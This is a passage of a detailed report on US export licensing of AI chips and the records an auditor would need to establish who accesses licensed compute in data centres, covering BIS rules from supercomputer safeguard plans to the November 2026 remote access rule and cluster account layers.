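# Audit evidence for access to export-licensed AI chips: people, privileges, locations and licence terms

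## Export licences for AI chips and what their access conditions say

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, normally to a named recipient for a stated use. Governments license weapons this way, and also goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, some chemicals and fast computers. Since October 2022 the United States has used export licences to limit who can obtain AI chips, the processors in large data centres that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Nearly all leading AI chips come from American designers or from factories that use American technology, so the rules also apply to data centres in countries whose own governments do not license these chips.

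Three events can require a licence under the EAR. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within a single foreign country. The item doesn't have to move, so the owner of a server in Kuala Lumpur may need a licence to put it to a new use even if it stays in the same rack.

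The company that ships the chips usually applies for the licence and holds it. It may be a chip designer, a server maker or a distributor, and it often has no part in running the data centre. The EAR make the holder responsible for telling the other parties, in writing, which conditions apply to them. A licence also covers only the transaction described in the application, so a statement there about the site or its customers can matter as much as a condition that BIS wrote. In this report, "licence terms" means both the conditions and the statements in the application. "Licensed compute" means restricted chips installed under a licence, or under a standing authorisation with conditions of its own.

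### Who controls the chips after delivery

Unlike a machine tool in a factory, AI chips in a data centre rarely have a single owner who also runs them. Suppose that an investment fund buys several thousand chips and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company, as the operator, administers the chips and sells time on them. It rents a hall from a landlord, who supplies the power, guards and door badges. It also pays a security contractor, who needs powerful accounts to monitor the software for intrusions. Customers use the chips over the internet, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). One of these customers may be a reseller with customers of its own.

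Each party in this chain has partial control over the chips. The fund can sell them or order them moved. The operator creates accounts, assigns chips to customers and updates the firmware, the low-level software inside each device. The landlord's guards decide who can touch the hardware. The contractor may be able to read logs or reset passwords. A customer's own administrator can usually add users without asking the operator, so the operator may see one customer when forty people are using the chips. A privilege is something an account or person can do to a system, and privileges range from submitting a job to replacing the firmware.

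The records are divided among several companies, as control is. The landlord has the badge logs, the operator has the account lists and billing records, and only the reseller knows who it resells to. If a regulator asks the licence holder for proof of who used the chips, the holder may have none of these records and be able to get them only by contract.

BIS has dealt with this split by placing duties on more than one party. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre's owner, its operator or another party that makes a transfer can be required to obtain a licence. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a January 2026 rule sets requirements for physical security and customer screening for some sales to China, and assigns the screening to the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the goods. This screening, called know your customer (KYC), covers a customer's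 identity, owners and intended use.

### Why access matters separately from shipment

A shipping control keeps hardware out of a country but does much less to stop people there from using that hardware remotely. An engineer in Shanghai can use a server in Malaysia as if it were local, apart from a small delay. The engineer can upload data, train a model for two months and download the result, and customs officers in either country will have nothing to inspect.

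For years BIS did not treat this kind of rental as an export. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It similarly reasoned that a company that let foreigners use software hosted on its American server had exported nothing, so long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

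In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the recipient was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a trade-law summary of that month's rules. The same applied if the recipient's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, was headquartered there. The embargoed countries make up Country Group D:5 in the EAR. There were 22 of them in 2023, and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, matters most for AI chips.

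Under these two positions, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needed a US licence to take delivery of restricted chips in Singapore. By the advisory opinions' reasoning, however, it could rent any number of the same chips from a Singapore data centre without a licence.

There is now a dispute over how far that reasoning protected the data centres themselves. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* summarises guidance from before the new rule, in which BIS restated that the headquarters test still applied to chip sales and added that bona fide data centre operators complying with the EAR did not have to stop using chips they already had. The November rule is less reassuring. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rule makes a series of "significant but contestable assertions"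 about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese-headquartered companies remotely. Anyone auditing chips installed before November 2026 should probably not assume that the old opinions settle the matter.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

The change came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to align protections on remote access with existing controls on physical shipment. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. It is an interim final rule, which means BIS put it into force before taking public comments. Johnson (2026), in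 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this route for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

The central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that provides significant computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. BIS will review applications case by case.

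Almost every phrase in that provision creates something for an auditor to establish.

The EAR rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that peaks at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips. About 750 chips of that kind, a small part of a modern AI data centre, reach the threshold.

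The rule covers data centres "wherever located", in BIS's words, and depends on where the customer is headquartered. A data centre in Norway with a large enough Chinese customer is therefore covered. Some early coverage was unclear about this; Johnson, for example, describes the restrictions as falling on data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

Splitting a customer's work between two buildings does not necessarily keep it below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or across "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, and it lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects for industry comment. The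 treatment of several customers who each stay below the threshold would also merit comment, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence of its preamble and to services to "companies" a few sentences later. Until BIS says otherwise, an operator would be prudent to count those customers together.

*Knowledge* has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so or will be so, and a regulator may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. An exporter therefore gains little by not asking whom a data centre serves. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. Access may also be direct or indirect, so a reseller's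 customers are relevant as well as the operator's.

*Later changes in use.* An exporter can ship in good faith to a data centre with no Chinese customers, and the operator can sign one a year later. The wide meaning of "transfer" covers this change. BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain a licence once the data centre starts to provide computing above the threshold. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the company now holding the chips took part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement. The EAR often release foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but not where there is knowledge of the prohibited end use.

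One check at shipment is therefore not enough. A customer list that was accurate on delivery can be out of date within a week, and a new customer at the data centre can create a duty to get a licence, possibly without the exporter knowing.

A data centre that was already providing such companies with computing above the threshold before the rule was published, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which means by 17 February 2027. Under the rule, a data centre that does not will "face future export restrictions". The 90-day deadline does not cover chips on their way to a buyer, which have a separate, conditional 30-day clause.

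This last requirement comes closest to regulating the rental itself, because BIS now tells a data centre to get a licence to keep serving an existing customer, even if it ships nothing and changes no use. Elsewhere in § 744.24, moving or transferring a chip is what needs a licence, and the rental matters as the purpose of the transaction. This leaves the principle of the 2009 opinion formally standing, and Wiley reads the rule as materially narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

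The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the chips are doing, so an operator who relies on it needs some evidence about the workload, which even a complete record of the customer's identity does not provide. This particular control also does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI processors need in large amounts, when it is a separate item.

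The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to someone other than the approved recipient. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS attaches this exemption to the five-country requirement, and its summary of the remote access control lists only an exception for recommender systems. An American cloud company in Malaysia may therefore receive its chips without a licence but still need one before it rents a thousand of them to a Chinese customer.

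### Conditions, authorisations and thresholds

An auditor at a data centre may be checking compliance with a condition of a licence, a condition of a standing authorisation, or a threshold above which someone needs a licence. The same log can be strong evidence of a violation in one case and irrelevant in another, so the audit needs to specify which one it is checking.

A licence condition is a specific undertaking tied to a specific transaction. For example, in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that moved some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. The rule's text in the Federal Register calls for the ultimate consignee to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. To check such a condition, an auditor needs to see both the written procedures and evidence that staff followed them for actual customers.

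Under a standing authorisation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a recipient in advance, and exporters can then send it goods without a licence for each shipment. The main example is the Data Center Validated End User authorisation (Data Center VEU). BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created it to make exports to approved data centres quick and reliable, with reporting duties in return. These conditions apply to the site or company for as long as the authorisation lasts. Some are much easier to check than others, as two conditions drafted for a related scheme show. That scheme was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework of January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. In the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, an approved company had to give BIS 60 days' notice before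 moving chips from one country to another. An auditor could test this with just the dates of the notice and the move. Certain companies also had to keep no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries. An auditor could test this only with a complete count of qualifying chips across the company, its parents and all its subsidiaries, since any missing chip distorts the share.

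The threshold in § 744.24 is different because an operator below it has made no commitments. The operator may hold no licence, so there may be no document to compare its records with. The auditor has to find out whether it should have had one, which means checking that the total computing it provided to a whole class of customers stayed under the threshold. The main difficulty is establishing that the records are complete, because leaving out a customer or misidentifying a parent company makes the total look smaller, whether it was done by mistake or on purpose.

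Suppose a customer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen connects once. If the licence allows access only to named customers and does not name this one, the connection is a violation, and one reliable log entry proves it. Under the threshold rule, the same entry proves very little, because the auditor still has to find out how many chips the customer could use, whether linked sites add to that number, and whether the work was a recommender system. If the total exceeds 12,000,000 and BIS grants a licence, the operator will then have conditions to meet too, and the single log entry may become important again.

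Outsiders seldom see the conditions in individual licences. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute underlying the EAR, protects licence applications and related information from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore have to infer what licences contain from published rules and authorisations. These are a decent guide because BIS also writes the licences, but an actual licence may be stricter or looser on any point. An auditor who has the licence should work from it and from the application behind it.

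Whatever the exact terms, the evidence has to answer four questions.

1. **Who can get in?** This covers people with keys to the building as well as people with accounts, and for each customer account it includes the company behind it and that company's ultimate parent. The basic source is the entitlement record, which lists the privileges an account holds at a given time, whether or not anyone uses them.
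2. **What can they do once inside?** Entitlement records give the possibilities. Session records show what happened in a particular connection: the account, the time, the origin, the target and the actions. Usage records show which chips a customer had, for how long and how heavily it used them.
3. **Where are the chips, and where are the users?** For the chips, part of the answer can come from attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or state, made with a key held in its hardware. For users, location and nationality of ownership are separate facts, and § 744.24 turns on ownership: an engineer in Paris may work for a company in Hangzhou.
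4. **Does all this match the terms?** Answering takes reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same facts and explaining every mismatch. If the operator's bills show 900 chips rented to a customer and its account list shows 600, somebody has to account for the other 300.

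## Records that export rules have required from data centres

BIS asked foreign computer centres for user lists and usage logs long before it had rules on AI chips. Its published rules since about 2001 give a fair idea of which records a regulator already thinks it can demand. They are weaker evidence of what happened in practice, because centres may not have kept the required logs and officials may not have read them.

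The timing of a record matters about as much as its content. An operator may declare a fact once in an application, report it every six months, or keep it on file until an official asks for it. A declared customer list soon goes out of date. A log on the operator's server may show a new customer within seconds, but BIS can't use the log if the server overwrites it before anyone asks for it.

### Safeguards for exported supercomputers

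In the early 2000s, Supplement No. 3 to part 742 of the EAR listed 36 safeguard conditions that the government could attach to a licence for a "high performance computer", the official term for a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, chose the conditions for each sale. The buyer signed a safeguard plan accepting them, and the export control authority of the buyer's country certified the plan.

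The conditions barred nationals of the most restricted countries from physical or computational access without written permission from the US government, and from having a password or user ID. Nobody could run work on their behalf, and the centre could not knowingly connect to a network they operated. Security staff decided which users were acceptable. A technical committee, with at least one member from the exporter, approved every account and kept an accurate list of users.

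The test here was a person's nationality, which a passport copy could establish, but a copy is little help in applying the ownership test in § 744.24.

The old list covered privileges in more detail than anything BIS has published for AI chips. The operating system had to label every job as either development or production. In development mode, users could write, edit and compile programs once staff had verified that the application matched the agreed use. In production mode, they had the full power of the machine but could not change any program, and each program needed a certificate from the security staff and the exporter's representatives before it ran. A user who altered a program therefore could not run the new version at full scale without a second check, which made it harder to turn an approved weather model into a weapons simulation. This was workable on one machine running a few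 stable programs, but an AI cloud probably could not operate this way because its customers change their code many times a day.

The computer had to stay in one secure building. Terminals outside the facility generally needed prior authorisation. Any that BIS's predecessor allowed had to have equivalent physical security, a dedicated line and tight limits on the resources they could use. Data from outside first went through a separate processor where staff could examine it.

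The supplement also required usage logs to give at least the user, the date, the times of use and the amount of system time, and authorisation logs to give the user, the project's name and its purpose. With both, an inspector could compare what somebody had permission to do with what they had used. The operating system also recorded the execution characteristics of each production job, to build a statistical profile of the program. A licence could set a monthly allowance of processor time, and the centre needed written permission to exceed it.

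Security staff checked the usage logs daily and kept them for at least a year. They wrote monthly usage reports with the exporter's representatives. An independent consultant audited the centre every quarter; the end user paid the consultant, but both governments had to approve the choice. The end user also had to accept a short-notice physical inspection at least once a year.

The exporter's staff did all the maintenance, kept an audit system for spare parts and had to be present when someone created an account. An auditor could therefore compare records from two organisations with first-hand knowledge of the same event. With AI chips, the licence holder may never visit the data centre, so an auditor has to find a second record elsewhere.

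Few buyers probably faced all 36 conditions, because banks, insurers and airline reservation systems were usually eligible for a reduced set. In 2006 the government dropped the long list. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) removed the EAR section on high performance computers. According to BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the same amendment deleted Supplement No. 3 but kept the requirement for a safeguard plan, moving it to the application rules in part 748.

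The standard plan that BIS used afterwards was far shorter, with no quarterly consultant and no production mode. The end user still had to run software that admitted only authorised people, limited usage and generated logs, and had to keep the logs for at least two years. US inspectors could examine the programs and logs and check whether every user was acceptable. BIS also required post-shipment reports on the more powerful machines shipped to a middle tier of countries that included China.

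The plan banned "remote computational access" unless BIS authorised it. If BIS did, the end user had to keep audit trails of all users. Computational access meant the ability to create, load or execute a program, including system administration. It excluded retrieving stored data or entering transactions into an approved program, as a bank clerk does. The definition applies fairly well to AI. A customer who trains a model on rented chips has computational access, as does the operator's administrator, but someone who types questions into a finished chatbot arguably does not.

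BIS was therefore restricting remote use through licence conditions before its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The opinion is compatible with those conditions because it addressed whether rental itself needs a licence, and a buyer who accepts a condition is bound by it whether or not rental needs a licence.

BIS's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* shows that a signature can be weak evidence. In the sample, a fictional company buys a 16-processor server, and one person signs to certify that the company "and all the remote access end-users" will obey the conditions. The remote users do not sign, and the form has no space for their names, so an auditor who has the signed plan must still find out who they were.

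In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with any application to send a high performance computer to the middle tier of countries, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. It is unclear whether a rack of AI servers counts as a high performance computer, because the paragraph on these computers gives no performance figure and the newer paragraphs on AI chips directly below it do not mention safeguard plans. Even if a rack does not count, BIS could presumably impose the same terms as conditions of an individual licence.

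### Applications and half-yearly reports under Data Center VEU

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied some of these ideas in a rule for approving companies in advance. The Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme was open to data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it could ask each applicant for extensive documentation.

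The application had to list the applicant's current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstance prevented it. The applicant also had to disclose any dealings with organisations on US restricted-party lists, such as the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. For staff, it had to describe its policies on physical access to the site and logical access, meaning access through accounts and networks.

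BIS asked applicants for plans covering privileges and activity, including plans for logging and monitoring, personnel security, and technology control. The technology control plan had to describe how much computing each end use required. A cloud provider also had to describe the standard configuration it gave its tenants and how it managed their identities and access. The applicant had to explain its network and name its service providers, which would include some of the contractors and landlords who hold part of the evidence.

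A logging plan is useful to an auditor mainly because it shows which logs should exist, so the operator has to explain any missing month. It does not record what any user did. The rule also left the plan's content to the applicant and set no minimum fields for a log, as the old supercomputer text had done.

Two features kept the application from going stale. The rule treated everything in it as a continuing representation, so the applicant had to report any material change promptly, even after approval. And an approved data centre had to report twice a year, by 15 July for the first half and by 15 January for the second. The report covered:

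- the current inventory of chips and other items it had received under the authorisation;
- the dates on which they arrived and who received them;
- how the data centre was using its computing power;
- its current customers, with a description of what each one used.

The last item comes closest to what an auditor of remote access needs, but the word "current" leaves a gap. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips from February to May. The July report covers January to June, but the operator could leave this customer out because, read literally, "current" excludes customers whose rentals ended before the report was written. A careful regulator would ask for every customer during the period, with the start and end dates of each rental. Even then, chips that arrived in the first week of January might not appear in a report until the middle of July.

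Chip movements were better documented. Companies that reexported items to an approved data centre filed their own half-yearly reports, which listed quantities, values and destinations. Exporters and reexporters also had to give the data centre written notice of what they shipped, and both sides had to keep the notices. If a supplier's notices add up to 4,096 chips and the data centre's inventory shows 4,000, the auditor has 96 chips to trace.

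BIS could attach conditions in the approval letter. Its examples included barring access by people working for entities or countries of concern, and a commitment not to provide them with computing power above set thresholds. BIS had considered a cap on remote computing as a condition for trusted data centres two years before § 744.24 made such a cap a licensing threshold for everyone.

The operator also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The rule expressly allowed them to review the certifications, the half-yearly reports and other records "related to activities covered" by the authorisation. That phrase probably includes session records, but an operator with nervous customers might dispute this. The rule did not fix how long the data centre itself had to keep its raw logs.

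### Supplement No. 10 and the outside assessor

In January 2025, BIS made these expectations much more precise in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The supplement set conditions for approved data centre companies, including the limits on moving chips between countries described earlier. It contains the fullest list of required records that BIS has published for AI chips.

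The half-yearly report became a count of chips at each facility, covering the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. The company had to give the numbers and types of chips it had bought, transferred and installed, and identify who received the transfers. It also had to account for chips received but not yet installed, and for those that had left the count through loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. These categories matter for an audit because a chip on its way to a smuggler can look much like one that failed and went for disposal. The supplement also required verifiable disposal procedures, an inventory check when each shipment arrived, and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering in transit.

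The company had to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre "or corresponding systems", which includes remote administrators as well as technicians on site. For unescorted access to the site, the supplement required the company to screen people against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. Former employees of private companies from those places could still be given this access after extra checks on any continuing ties.

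Such vetting leaves a file on each person with a dated decision. An auditor can compare those files with the badge system and the list of administrator accounts, and record a finding for anyone who has a badge or an account but no file. The vetting did not obviously extend to customers' own engineers. The company had to carry out due diligence on end users, but the supplement's periodic report gave the number of chips and did not list customers.

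The company had to "establish accountability for usage" and "generate logs and other records of usage". Both phrases come word for word from the supercomputer safeguards. BIS added that the logs should include the use of third-party application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another, and of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company had to keep all records connected with the conditions for five years, compared with two in the last supercomputer plan, and give them to BIS on request. It also had to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement.

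The supplement required compliance with NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. It did not list the fields of a log. FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government use, and High is its most demanding level. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP's office and to have completed the certification of at least one High-level cloud provider.

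An assessor of this kind can establish that a data centre has a working system for granting accounts and recording their use, which matters because logs from a badly run system may be worthless. But the attestation covers only the security controls, so a data centre could pass while renting its chips, under a documented contract, to a customer whom the licence excludes. BIS would still need someone to compare the customer records with the licence terms.

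The supplement also partly addressed the split between ownership and control. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the owner of the chips was supposed to apply. An applicant that could not certify everything itself had to identify the other companies involved, and BIS could require written assurances from them. This would give BIS at least a list of companies to ask for the missing records.

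BIS gave companies 120 days from publication, until mid-May 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and a full year to comply with the paragraphs on baseline security, usage logging and personnel vetting. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The logging and vetting duties therefore never took practical effect, and no evidence from practice shows how much compliance would have cost or what violations the records would have revealed.

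The supplement is very probably no longer law. It was still in the published regulations in August 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and amended part 748, which contained the supplement. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced the supplement and created the categories it depends on. Some doubt remains because the summary of the November rule does not name the supplement, and Morrison Foerster describes the removal of "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. An auditor should confirm the removal in the amended text of part 748, and also check which version of the Data Center VEU conditions now applies, because the AI Diffusion Rule had changed those too.

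The supplement is a useful precedent either way, because it shows that BIS officials thought they could require five-year logs and a yearly outside assessment by regulation.

### Declarations for H200-class exports to China

A year later, BIS eased its licence review for some chips exported to China itself and required a different set of facts from applicants. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, of which Nvidia's H200 is the best known. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the applicant must supply a long certification.

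The applicant must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who will rent the chips as IaaS and who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list must also include companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places. It leaves out most of Country Group D:5, so an operator cannot reuse it unchanged as a customer list for § 744.24.

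The exporter will rarely know these users, so BIS requires it to get their names from the ultimate consignee or another party to the deal that knows them. The list may therefore reach BIS third-hand. It covers *intended* users, and the certification contains no general duty to update it. If an auditor finds an unlisted company in the session records, that is a discrepancy, but whether it is also a violation depends on the licence and on who the company is.

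The demand for "rigorous" KYC procedures is in the preamble, not in the regulation itself. The certification in the regulation requires the applicant to obtain a description of the consignee's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. Those procedures must aim to prevent remote access by military and intelligence users or certain restricted parties, and remote access for weapons-related uses.

According to the preamble, the receiving facility must also manage and limit IaaS to prevent unauthorised access. The regulation sets out specific undertakings for this, which the applicant verifies through the consignee if necessary. An IaaS provider must not give the prohibited parties remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. It must also not transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users not on the licence, unless BIS authorises it.

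Usage records are not enough to check that last undertaking. A record that a customer had 500 chips for six weeks does not show where the finished model went. The auditor would need records of large files leaving the storage system, with their destinations. Even those would not show where the weights went after the customer had legitimately downloaded them to its own machines.

A single line in the certification requires the applicant to describe physical security at the consignee. The rule sets no minimum standard for it, whereas Supplement No. 10 even banned windows in server rooms.

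The independent testing is stricter. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes, including their TPP and memory bandwidth. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It can choose a representative sample from each batch to test. The results are good evidence of what the exporter shipped, because the laboratory has little reason to lie. They do not show who uses the chips afterwards, and the rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers that an inspector in China could later look for.

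BIS has said that it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the published rule does not require half-yearly reports on customers or usage. It is odd that BIS asked for regular reports from trusted data centres outside the embargoed countries but, at least publicly, asks for one-time declarations when chips go to China. Individual licences may well require regular reports under conditions that outsiders cannot see.

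### Records that every licence brings with it

Part 762 of the EAR sets a general duty to keep records, which underlies all the special regimes. It applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a transaction subject to the EAR. They must keep the transaction's documents, such as contracts, correspondence, invoices and financial records, for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The five years run from the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport or diversion, and the end of the transaction.

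Under the rules in force in August 2026, applicants for a licence to export the most advanced AI chips had to attach a purchase order or equivalent contract, and BIS generally limited the licensed quantity to the quantity on the order. Applicants also had to state the total TPP of each item. An auditor therefore starts with a maximum number of chips and a figure in the same unit as the threshold in § 744.24.

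The general duty is of limited help in establishing who used the chips, because it mainly requires operators to preserve records and does little to make them create logs that their systems don't already produce. Part 762 also covers other records that pertain to a transaction, and a lawyer could argue that this includes login records from a licensed cluster. I think a licence condition that specifically requires those records would be a safer basis for an audit.

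Jurisdiction is another limit. BIS may find it hard to enforce part 762 against a Malaysian operator with no American parent, staff or assets. Its main leverage over such a company is that it can refuse it more chips. The exporter can help by requiring the operator, by contract, to keep the access records and hand them over on request.

The five-year retention period can also end while the chips are still in use. An exporter that ships chips in January 2026 may discard its records in January 2031 if no later event extends the period, even though some of the chips could still be running or have passed to a second owner. The November 2026 rule also amended part 762, so an auditor should check the current text for the exact duties.

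### What BIS learns once, regularly or only on request

The table sorts the main records by how they reach the regulator. "Once" means a party declares the fact in an application, plan or certification. "Regular" means the party reports or renews the information at intervals or with each shipment, and "held" means the record stays on file until an official asks for it or visits. The supercomputer row lists the full set of conditions, and BIS's predecessor could impose all or some of them. None of the regimes expressly requires regular reports of where remote users connect from.

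| Regime | Who can get in? | What can they do? | Where are the chips and users? | Does it match the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer safeguards, early 2000s | Once: ban on restricted nationals. Held: list of users and their projects | Regular: monthly usage reports. Held: usage logs, at least one year | Once: one secure building, remote terminals only with permission | Regular: quarterly outside audit, yearly inspection |
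| Standard safeguard plan, after 2006 | Once: ban on listed nationals. Held: audit trail of any remote users | Held: usage logs, at least two years | Once: secure facility, no transfer without permission | Held: programs, logs and user checks, open to inspection |
| Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Once: staff access policies, potential customers. Regular: current customers | Once: logging plan, identity management. Regular: description of each customer's use | Once: sites and network. Regular: chip inventory | Held: certifications, reports and related records, open to on-site review |
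| Supplement No. 10, January 2025 (never enforced) | Once: vetting plan. Held: vetting records, five years | Held: usage logs, five years | Regular: chip count for each facility, with losses and resales | Regular: yearly outside attestation of security controls |
| H200-class exports to China, January 2026 | Once: intended remote users from eight places, description of KYC | Once: undertakings on IaaS, model weights and trained algorithms | Once: description of physical security, location of listed users | Regular: laboratory test of a sample from each shipment |
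| General EAR duties | Held: contracts and correspondence, five years | No specific usage log | Once: quantity and total TPP. Held: shipping records, five years | Held: transaction records, which BIS can demand |

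## Records of accounts and privileges

BIS has asked data centres for lists of users since the supercomputer rules, but an AI cluster has several such lists, and a person missing from one can have full privileges on another. The technician who replaces a failed chip may have no account at all. An administrator in another country may be able to rewrite that chip's firmware without appearing on any customer list. To establish who could reach the chips and what they could do, an auditor has to collect a list at each layer of the cluster.

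### The layers of an AI cluster

In a cluster of 1,024 licensed chips in 128 servers, guards, cleaners and technicians can get to the hardware. They can remove a chip, swap a disk or attach a keyboard, but without an account they can't ordinarily run a program. The badge system's authorisation list shows who could open the door. The door log shows whose badge opened it, but someone else may have used that badge, or two people may have entered on it. Neither record shows which rack somebody worked on, so the auditor also needs the maintenance tickets and, if the racks have locks, the key register.

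Another way in is the baseboard management controller, a second, much smaller computer inside each server that keeps running while the server itself is off. Anyone with full rights on it can cut the power, watch the screen remotely, start the server from their own disk image and usually replace firmware, all without an account on the server's operating system. These controllers often keep their own user lists, so this cluster may have 128 separate lists, and installers sometimes set the same password on every controller. An export of each controller's user list, with an inventory of firmware versions, is better evidence than the company's central staff directory, which omits these local accounts. The controllers also keep event logs, but these are small and new entries soon overwrite old ones, so the old entries are lost unless the operator has copied them elsewhere.

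The host is the server's main operating system. Some operators add a hypervisor, software that divides one server into several virtual machines for different customers. An administrator of either can install software, copy a customer's disk and normally read a customer's memory. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields that memory, can prevent the administrator from reading it, but the administrator can still reassign chips from one customer to another. The evidence of who has these privileges consists of the login keys on each host, the rules on who may act as "root" (the user with full control of the system), and the directory groups that those rules mention. Under a "bare-metal" contract, the operator rents out whole servers and the customer gets root access, so the customer controls these records.

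A scheduler or orchestrator above the hosts, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns jobs to chips. Its administrators can open a project for a new customer, raise a quota from 64 chips to 640, or in some set-ups run a job under another user's name. The scheduler's account database and role assignments are probably the most useful single source for an export audit, because quotas are set in numbers of chips, which an auditor can convert directly into TPP.

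Most of the people discussed so far work for the operator, the landlord or their contractors. The customer's own administrators can also add users and issue keys, and many connect their company's staff directory to the cloud service so that anyone in a certain group can log in. The operator's list may then have a single line for the group, whose members only the customer can name. Proof of who belonged to the group is in the customer's directory and its history, which the operator can get only if the contract provides for it.

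Job users are the engineers who submit work. They can run code of their choice, read the project's data and copy out a trained model. Project membership lists and login keys identify them, and the scheduler's job record shows which account submitted each job. An engineer can also use a job to run a web service on the rented chips and give other people passwords to it. Those people will not be on any list that the operator keeps.

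The last group uses a finished model through a website or an API. They send text and get text back, and some services also let them fine-tune the model, but they can't choose the program that runs. Whoever runs the service, often the customer, has the list of API keys and the request logs, though one key may belong to an app with a million users.

Even this limited access can expose a model's weights. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10) required companies to cap and monitor the output rate of every interface to the weights of the most advanced models. If the cap was high enough for somebody to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed API. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A chatbot sends a single user far less than that, but a busy service with thousands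 of users sends more in total.

### Which access a licence condition means

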